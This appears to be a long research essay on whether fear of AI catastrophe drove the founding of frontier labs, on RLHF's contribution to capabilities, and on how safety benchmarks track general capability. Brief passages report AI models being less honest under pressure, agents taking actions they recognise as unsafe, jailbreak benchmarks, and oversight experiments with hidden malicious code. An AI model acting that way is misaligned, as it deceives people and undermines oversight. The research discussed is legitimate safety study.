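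Altman had asked Musk whether they should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and the original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt. By late 1944 the Allies had evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues unsuccessfully petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the country had first refused published terms of surrender.

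OpenAI's first major success came in 2017, when its system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. The win convinced the founders that they needed far bigger computers. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Musk immediately said they had to raise much more money, and Sutskever testified that discussions about a for-profit company began then. Musk had already left the board when he told his co-founders in 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft supplied the first billion in 2019. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

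By then OpenAI was behaving much like any company with competitors. In October 2022 Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a small language model before a rival did, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email quoted by Willison (2026). This reasoning is consistent with both fear of a crowded race and a wish to protect a business. Altman still used the race argument in 2025, when he told a podcast host that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*).

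### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai", and said he might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been taunting him.

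Other evidence supports part of the claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) confirm that their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced Hassabis and Legg to DeepMind's first major funder at a conference. They say they now regard such effects "with ambivalence or regret". They quote Altman's remark about OpenAI as something he "once claimed", without accepting or denying it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, so the institute's ideas had certainly reached Altman. But in the post that describes the danger, Altman recommends a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the best thing on the subject. The words "more than anyone else" are also impossible to check.

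Yudkowsky had never wanted a new laboratory. He has said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation and thought, "so this is what humanity will elect to do". In a remark collected by Quotewise, he calls OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything" about the danger. By his account, its founders accepted his view of how powerful AI would become but worried about secret elites getting it, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

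### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had worried about AI well before that. He was co-lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, and Altman thanked him above all others for comments on the 2015 posts. Amodei had also already advanced the frontier of AI at OpenAI, where he led the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

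Amodei's reasons for leaving are harder to establish, since no court has made the founders' emails public. The founders have mostly described a disagreement about how seriously to take safety as models grew, and a wish to work with people they trusted. Distrust of Altman is also a plausible reason. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that in 2023 he had written a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Fortune, 2026). But he wrote it three years after the split, so it can't show what Amodei thought when he left.

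Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, later explaining that it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's decision delayed public access to this kind of chatbot by well under a year. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests, and from then on the company was plainly advancing the state of the art.

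In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Altman made a very similar argument when he wrote to Musk in 2015. Gan's model partly supports this argument, since rivals in the model slow down only partly when one laboratory holds back. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

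In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator that had access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. The redactions keep outsiders from checking the estimate. A company afraid of a race would make them, but so would a company protecting trade secrets.

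The estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show how much faster the field is moving because of Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much by using their own models, the world might have reached the same point only a little later without Anthropic.

On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February change. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the organisers' newsletter. The signers include Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause, but also accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many worried people have turned against the company.

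Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and that a leading company can influence rules and rivals. The claim about rivals can be partly checked. Anthropic published its first policy for handling dangerous models in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This looks like the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes, but the British government was also pressing all three companies for such policies before its November 2023 AI safety summit.

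Weaker promises may spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because of what rivals might do. If Anthropic influenced the first policies, its decision to drop that promise may influence later ones too.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

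In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier. He launched it publicly in July, aiming to "understand the true nature of the universe", and hired researchers from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft (Fortune, 2023). Musk's fear of AI clearly predated xAI, since he had voiced it for nine years. But he also had a grievance against OpenAI, which he had once sought to lead.

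The argument that a careful laboratory should reach AGI first, to keep it out of careless hands, fits xAI poorly. Musk told the court that xAI would probably not be the first company to reach AGI, according to Robertson (2026). A laboratory that expects to lose the race could still hope to influence the winner or act as a counterweight. xAI has probably sped up AI development only a little, because several laboratories were ahead of it when it began, though it added to the competition for chips and researchers.

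Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners a month later. The year before, he had helped lead a team at OpenAI devoted to controlling superintelligent AI, so here too the fear came before the company. The company promised to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until it had. This would free it from commercial pressure, but it also means that outsiders can hardly judge its progress. One of Sutskever's partners, Daniel Gross, joined Meta in 2025. A careful laboratory can therefore train or attract people who later work for less worried competitors.

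### The missing cases

These five cases can't show whether fear makes people build AI, because they include only people who worried and built. A survey of laboratory staff alone couldn't show this either. The table adds people who worried but didn't build, people who built but didn't worry, and people who did neither. "Worried" here means worried about catastrophe.

| | Built frontier AI or its chips | Did not build |
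| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence | MIRI, Geoffrey Hinton after 2023, Yoshua Bengio |
| Not worried | Google Brain, Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek | Most engineers who doubted that AGI was possible |

People who were not worried about AI risk also built a great deal. In 2016 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a journalist's email in the court documents. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. DeepSeek is harder to classify. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has talked about curiosity and Chinese innovation and hardly at all about extinction, but that is weak evidence that he is unworried. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, warned in 2025 that AI could eventually take most jobs, which is a worry about society rather than catastrophe.

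People who worried about AI but did not build it are easy to overlook because they left no companies behind. People can also change position in the table over time. MIRI says its original goal, in 2000, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky realised within three years that such AI might not share human values, and the institute now wants AI development to stop. Hinton spent decades on the neural networks behind today's AI and left Google only in 2023, when he began to warn about them. The next year, on winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he was proud that Sutskever, his former student, had fired Altman (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*). Bengio never joined a frontier laboratory, but in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. His place in the right-hand column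 depends on whether LawZero's work counts as building AI.

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, which allows a rare comparison between people of similar skill. LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years and called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", kept building. Hinton and Bengio, who came to fear a catastrophe, stopped advancing the frontier or stayed away from it. The five laboratories show the opposite pattern. But three people are a very small sample, and they also disagree about how powerful AI is. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human intelligence, so he has less to fear.

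Five of the nine builders in this table worried, so the ratio of worried to unworried builders is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. If half of the people who could have founded a laboratory were worried, in line with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the formula used earlier for laboratory staff implies that worried people were about 1.25 times as likely as others to build. Adding four more builders whose founders have shown little fear of catastrophe, such as Mistral in France and Alibaba in China, would lower the ratio to 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63, and worried people would look less likely to build. The table cannot settle the question because the result depends on which builders are included.

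The founding dates are more informative than the totals. DeepMind and OpenAI were the first companies founded specifically to build AGI that went on to reach the frontier, and both had founders who worried about AI. Altman has said "I cannot overstate how heretical it was" to talk of building AGI at the time, and that this put off nearly everyone (Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025)). People who thought AGI was impossible had no reason to fear it or to found a company to build it, so the perceived power of AI is an obvious confounder here too.

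Once AI began to make money, people could build it without believing in AGI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims before Microsoft invested. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that putting money into AI is now "traditional investment in something we know works". If worry about AI helped to predict who would found a laboratory in 2015, it is probably a much weaker predictor today.

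### How much sooner?

The strongest argument that OpenAI greatly accelerated AI is that it invested in bigger models when richer companies doubted they would work, and then forced those companies to follow. GPT-3 allows a rough estimate of the effect of that early investment. The table lists large language models by number of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters |
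| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |

In the six months to February 2020, the largest of these models from companies other than OpenAI doubled in size, from 8.3 to 17 billion parameters. Getting from 17 to 175 billion takes

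log₂(175 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.4

further doublings. At six months each, that is about 20 months, so another company would have matched GPT-3's size around October 2021, some 17 months late. Huawei actually got there 11 months after GPT-3, but it had the advantage of knowing that such a large model worked.

This trend is based on only two models, so the true delay could be longer or shorter. It could be longer because OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had encouraged other companies to build larger models, and without OpenAI the trend might have been slower. It could be shorter because by June 2020 Google had trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters, using a design that activates only some of them at a time. Size is also a crude measure of ability. A delay of one to two years is a reasonable guess for GPT-3 alone.

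ChatGPT may have mattered more, because it changed how fast everyone else moved. Google had shown a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. According to TBPN Digest, OpenAI's launch forced Google to respond, and Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that people were far more tolerant of a chatbot's errors than Google had assumed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* argues that the arms race started earlier, with the money OpenAI's founders raised because they feared that AGI would have a single owner.

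But the main ingredients existed without these founders. Google Brain researchers published the transformer, the design behind all these language models, in 2017. Two former Google engineers, neither known for fearing AI, opened a public chatbot service, Character.AI, about ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Because the technology was ready and computing was getting cheaper, someone else would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two.

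Those who think the laboratories made little difference also point out how closely the companies follow one another. In an early 2026 discussion between Hassabis and Amodei, transcribed by Versolexis, the moderator recalled that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier. Since then, OpenAI had declared a "Code Red" over the competition. If any leader can fall behind within a year, removing one laboratory should delay progress by months at most.

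But rivals can be close because they copy each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. That gap measures how long it took to follow OpenAI, and following can be much faster than making the discovery alone. Several of the closest rivals also had founders who feared AI, so they don't show what would have happened without such people.

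In an invented example, OpenAI reaches a milestone in January 2020. Without OpenAI, another laboratory with worried founders would have reached it in July 2020. Without either, a third would have reached it in January 2021, and the first company with unworried founders would have reached it in January 2023.

| Laboratories removed | Milestone reached | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | January 2020 | – |
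| OpenAI only | July 2020 | 6 months |
| Either of the other two only | January 2020 | None |
| All three | January 2023 | 3 years |

OpenAI's founders could truthfully say that they had brought the milestone forward by only six months, and the other two could say that they had made no difference, yet together the three brought it forward by three years. Each founder who reasons that "someone will build it anyway" may be right only because other worried people reason the same way. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, testified that laboratory leaders, including those at Google DeepMind, felt they were in a race they couldn't leave (PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*).

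Even insiders are bad at predicting how much a laboratory will matter. In 2018 Musk wrote that without far more money and better execution, OpenAI had zero chance of mattering beside Google, "Not 1%", and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis" (PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*). Four years later Google was rushing to answer ChatGPT. Google's internal plans from 2020 to 2022 could narrow the range of estimates for how much ChatGPT sped up the race. If Google had scheduled a chatbot launch for 2023, ChatGPT brought the race forward by months. The effect was probably much larger if Google had meant to keep LaMDA unreleased indefinitely.

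## Safety research that also made AI more capable

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers who worried about AI risk developed partly as safety research. So a person can take up safety work out of worry and still make AI more capable. Whether the safety researchers in the career records should count as people who build AI depends on how often this happens.

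### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. A video game keeps score, so the reward is easy to write down, but nobody can easily write a formula for a clean table or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let the system learn the reward from people's choices. Working with Atari games and simulated robots, they repeated three steps:

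1. People watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the system's behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model.

If the clips score *r₁* and *r₂*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

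*P* = exp(*r₁*) ÷ (exp(*r₁*) + exp(*r₂*)).

If the reward model gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, it predicts about a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person then picks the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. The reward model can also score clips that nobody has watched, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

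Christiano and colleagues were concerned that a system may earn a badly written reward in ways nobody wanted, a problem they connected to published concerns about AI's goals diverging from people's. They also hoped to "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The six authors included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who had both already written about AI's dangers. Other researchers had been training simpler systems on human ratings since at least 2011, so the group's main contribution was to make the idea work with large neural networks.

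### From robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he tried RLHF on a language model at OpenAI in mid-2017, with poor results. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Others later prepared the method for OpenAI's products.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

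People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to guide it. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

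RLHF made it easier for people to use abilities the model already had. The small model did not know more than the large one, and RLHF even lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. RLHF did not directly create dangerous new abilities, but revenue from a more useful product can fund a bigger model.

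OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT and added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year, according to OpenAI.

### Did RLHF set off the race?

Two months after the launch, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He argued that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In a footnote added later, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is about four days).

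He also thought later safety work needed RLHF. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technique of learning a reward from costly human judgements. Researchers also learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded.

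Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Christiano and Habryka turned out to be closer than they had seemed once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF alone brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought imitation would have had a very similar effect, which implies that RLHF made a difference of days. But Habryka worried even more that the race had brought in large companies he considered less careful,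 an effect that these estimates don't include.

### Which claims can be checked

Researchers can test whether RLHF beats imitation, though nobody can check the number of weeks. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested comparing two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But the newer model may also have had better training data, and the older one seems to have already benefited from human feedback by imitating answers that reviewers had rated highly.

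Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for its hostility. He thought Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. He was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Both men could still be right if imitation does nearly as well as RLHF on ordinary requests but much worse when thousands of people are trying to provoke the chatbot. A company could test this by training the same model each way and exposing both versions to the same hostile users.

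Determining whether other companies would soon have adopted RLHF would require knowing their internal plans. Christiano named John Schulman, whom the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2024) credits with leading the creation of ChatGPT, as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had warned him.

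The claim that safety research needed RLHF early looks weaker, partly because Christiano concedes that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have worked on something else until larger models existed, and by then others might have developed RLHF. If others would soon have developed it anyway, both the harm and the benefit of doing it first were small.

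### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such questions with data in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and put every test on the same scale. They then combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

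For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety score and by capabilities score, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
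| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
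| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Pairs of capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table follow general ability at least as closely as capabilities benchmarks follow each other. Around half of all the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. The correlations in the middle of the table are uncertain because they are based on only 26 models. Even if the models were independent of each other, the true correlation for Discrim-Eval could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

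How strongly a calibration score correlates with accuracy can depend on how researchers calculate it. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Two common measures are the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and RMS calibration error, which had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error, equal to *p*(1 − *p*) for a model that is right with probability *p*. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets 0.09, and one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so only accuracy explains the difference.

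One reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary by the same team, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Capability and safety could then rise together without either causing the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and called them a starting point.

The correlations show which safety scores rise as models become more capable. They also don't measure how much a safety method added to capability, which is what Habryka and Christiano disagreed about in the case of RLHF. A property can follow capability closely across models and still change a lot with a particular technique. With InstructGPT, for example, people liked a model's answers far more even though the model was no bigger.

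### Later studies

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and partly confirmed the overlap between safety and capability benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. One widely used bias test says only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

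Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked models differently, and that two benchmarks gave more similar rankings if both used an AI judge than if both were meant to test the same property. A low correlation with capability may therefore mean only that a benchmark doesn't measure anything consistently.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including one in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' scores on this test, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated with general knowledge at only 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. Correlations from small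 samples can be misleading, which is also a concern for Ren and colleagues' results.

In tests of behaviour rather than knowledge, more capable models are mostly no safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), models trained with more computing power tended to get more facts right (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several studies report that agents recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway.

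### The same test for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI whose work people can no longer judge unaided. One approach is to have AI systems debate each other. Like RLHF, scalable oversight could be necessary for safety and also good for business, because companies that want to train AI beyond human ability need reliable judgements of its work too.

Benchmarks for oversight research don't separate safety from capability. QuALITY has the highest correlation with capability in the table, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions meant partly for oversight experiments, has a correlation of 0.78. Wang and colleagues use GPQA as a measure of knowledge. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of making AI more capable.

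The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. A researcher can keep the model fixed and use GPQA to test whether a non-expert catches more wrong answers with an AI critic's help. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop keeping the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. In a better experiment, researchers would hide malicious code in some of an AI's work and count how much of it reviewers find with and without a safety method. They would also train a model using the method and measure how much it improved at ordinary programming. If reviewers caught 70% of the malicious code instead of 40% and the model's programming hardly improved, the method would mainly add safety.

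Building AI systems that do alignment research would be harder to separate from capabilities work, because a system that can design and run experiments on making AI safe can probably also design and run experiments on making it more capable.

### Withholding research or choosing other problems

If some safety research speeds up AI, worried researchers could avoid it or keep it secret. Christiano thinks this would be unwise for RLHF, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly when they found out what it could do. He also thinks that most useful safety work will happen on systems close to being dangerous, and that no one can count on other people never thinking of RLHF. One commenter replied that a delay would still help if people used the time well instead of rushing ahead afterwards.

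Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to leave properties that improve with scale to capabilities researchers. They also want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities. They argue that the choice of problems matters more if AI comes to automate AI research and little computing power is set aside for safety.

The plan in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* would keep safety researchers from duplicating work that companies will do anyway, but it relies on the benchmarks measuring what people fear. A model can score higher on TruthfulQA by learning more facts and still lie when lying is useful. The paper acknowledges that a high correlation with general capabilities may mean that a benchmark misses part of the property it is meant to measure.

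### What makes the difference

Safety research probably adds most to capability when it removes something that keeps customers from using AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removed two such obstacles by making answers more helpful and making chatbots less likely to embarrass the companies that sell them. By contrast, deleting a model's knowledge of biological weapons removes an ability and does nothing for most customers.

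It also matters whether a method works for goals besides safety. A reward model can learn almost any preference that people can express, so a company can use RLHF to make a chatbot honest, entertaining or good at selling insurance, while a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents has only one use. Training aimed at a specific danger can still be very effective. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that such training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would have.

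Research that only measures or demonstrates a danger usually adds less to AI capabilities, but it can still do harm. Christiano favours building small, controlled examples of AI systems that turn on their overseers. A commenter objected that the more closely such an example resembles a dangerous future system, the more it may need the same sources of capability.

Benchmark correlations are a poor guide to these differences. Sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable, so Ren and colleagues would favour work on it, but a method that reduced it by training models to give more accurate answers could also make them more useful. A more informative test would be to train the same model with and without each safety technique, then compare its safety, general ability and how much people want to use it. Ouyang and colleagues did much of this for RLHF and reported a large gain in usefulness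 ten months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

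## What the evidence implies for advocacy and field-building

People who try to raise concern about AI need to know what others will do once they are worried. Field-builders, who recruit, train, connect and fund people to work on AI safety, need to know whether their programmes for worried people also supply AI companies with engineers. Almost nobody has measured either effect directly, so campaigners and funders have to rely on surveys, a few cases and arithmetic.

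### Does a warning advertise AI?

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI is, or soon will be, very powerful. In the invented population used earlier to illustrate confounding, people who thought AI powerful were 50 percentage points more likely to use it, and worried people were 10 points less likely. If these beliefs caused both gaps, a warning that worried 100 more people would reduce the number of AI users by 10. If it also convinced 20 people that AI is powerful, it would add 10 users, for no net change. With these figures, a warning increases AI use if it convinces more than one person of AI's power for every five it worries.

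Nobody knows the real figures. The experiment outlined earlier, in which some people read about extinction and others only about AI's abilities, could measure them for AI use. For investment, researchers could give professional investors small sums of real money to divide between start-ups, and add a warning about catastrophe to the descriptions of randomly chosen AI companies. Laboratories and training programmes could ask applicants what first interested them in AI, though people who have since become worried may remember a warning better than their original reason, such as a video game.

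Records from September 2026 can't settle the matter. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the same time and, according to Nolan, briefed journalists that week on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Any of these events could have brought in customers, job applicants or investors.

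The best-known case of a warning drawing people into building AI is the founding of OpenAI. Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start it, at a time when, by Altman's account, talking about building AGI was heretical. Half of US adults now use chatbots, so most people probably learn less about AI's power from a warning than they would have then.

### The charge that extinction warnings are marketing

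Some critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Some opponents of AI share this view. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology.

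Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a milder version of the charge, without accusing anyone of lying. He accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that warnings about them help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). Customers may conclude that a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as managing their email.

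Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or higher. That is twice the 2023 median of 5%, but answers depend on how the question is worded. Nolan notes that in the 2022 survey, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of AI.

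Alexander also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger from superintelligence. Others have risked or given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Coxon resigned two months before his stock options vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

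These facts make it very unlikely that the founders invented their fear to sell AI. They don't refute Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still attract customers. Sincere people can also choose when to give a warning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of the chance of extinction weeks before the company's stock market debut, and Axios reports that many people saw this as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

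Advertising is better evidence of what companies think will sell. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Anthropic's filing for investors mentions existential risk only briefly. If the companies thought fear attracted money, we would expect more of it in both the commercials and the filing. But they may see no need to pay to spread it, since, as Jones complains, journalists already repeat the frightening predictions for free.

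In July 2026, 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). But people can dislike a company and still buy its product, so this doesn't show that the companies lost any customers because of warnings about AI risk.

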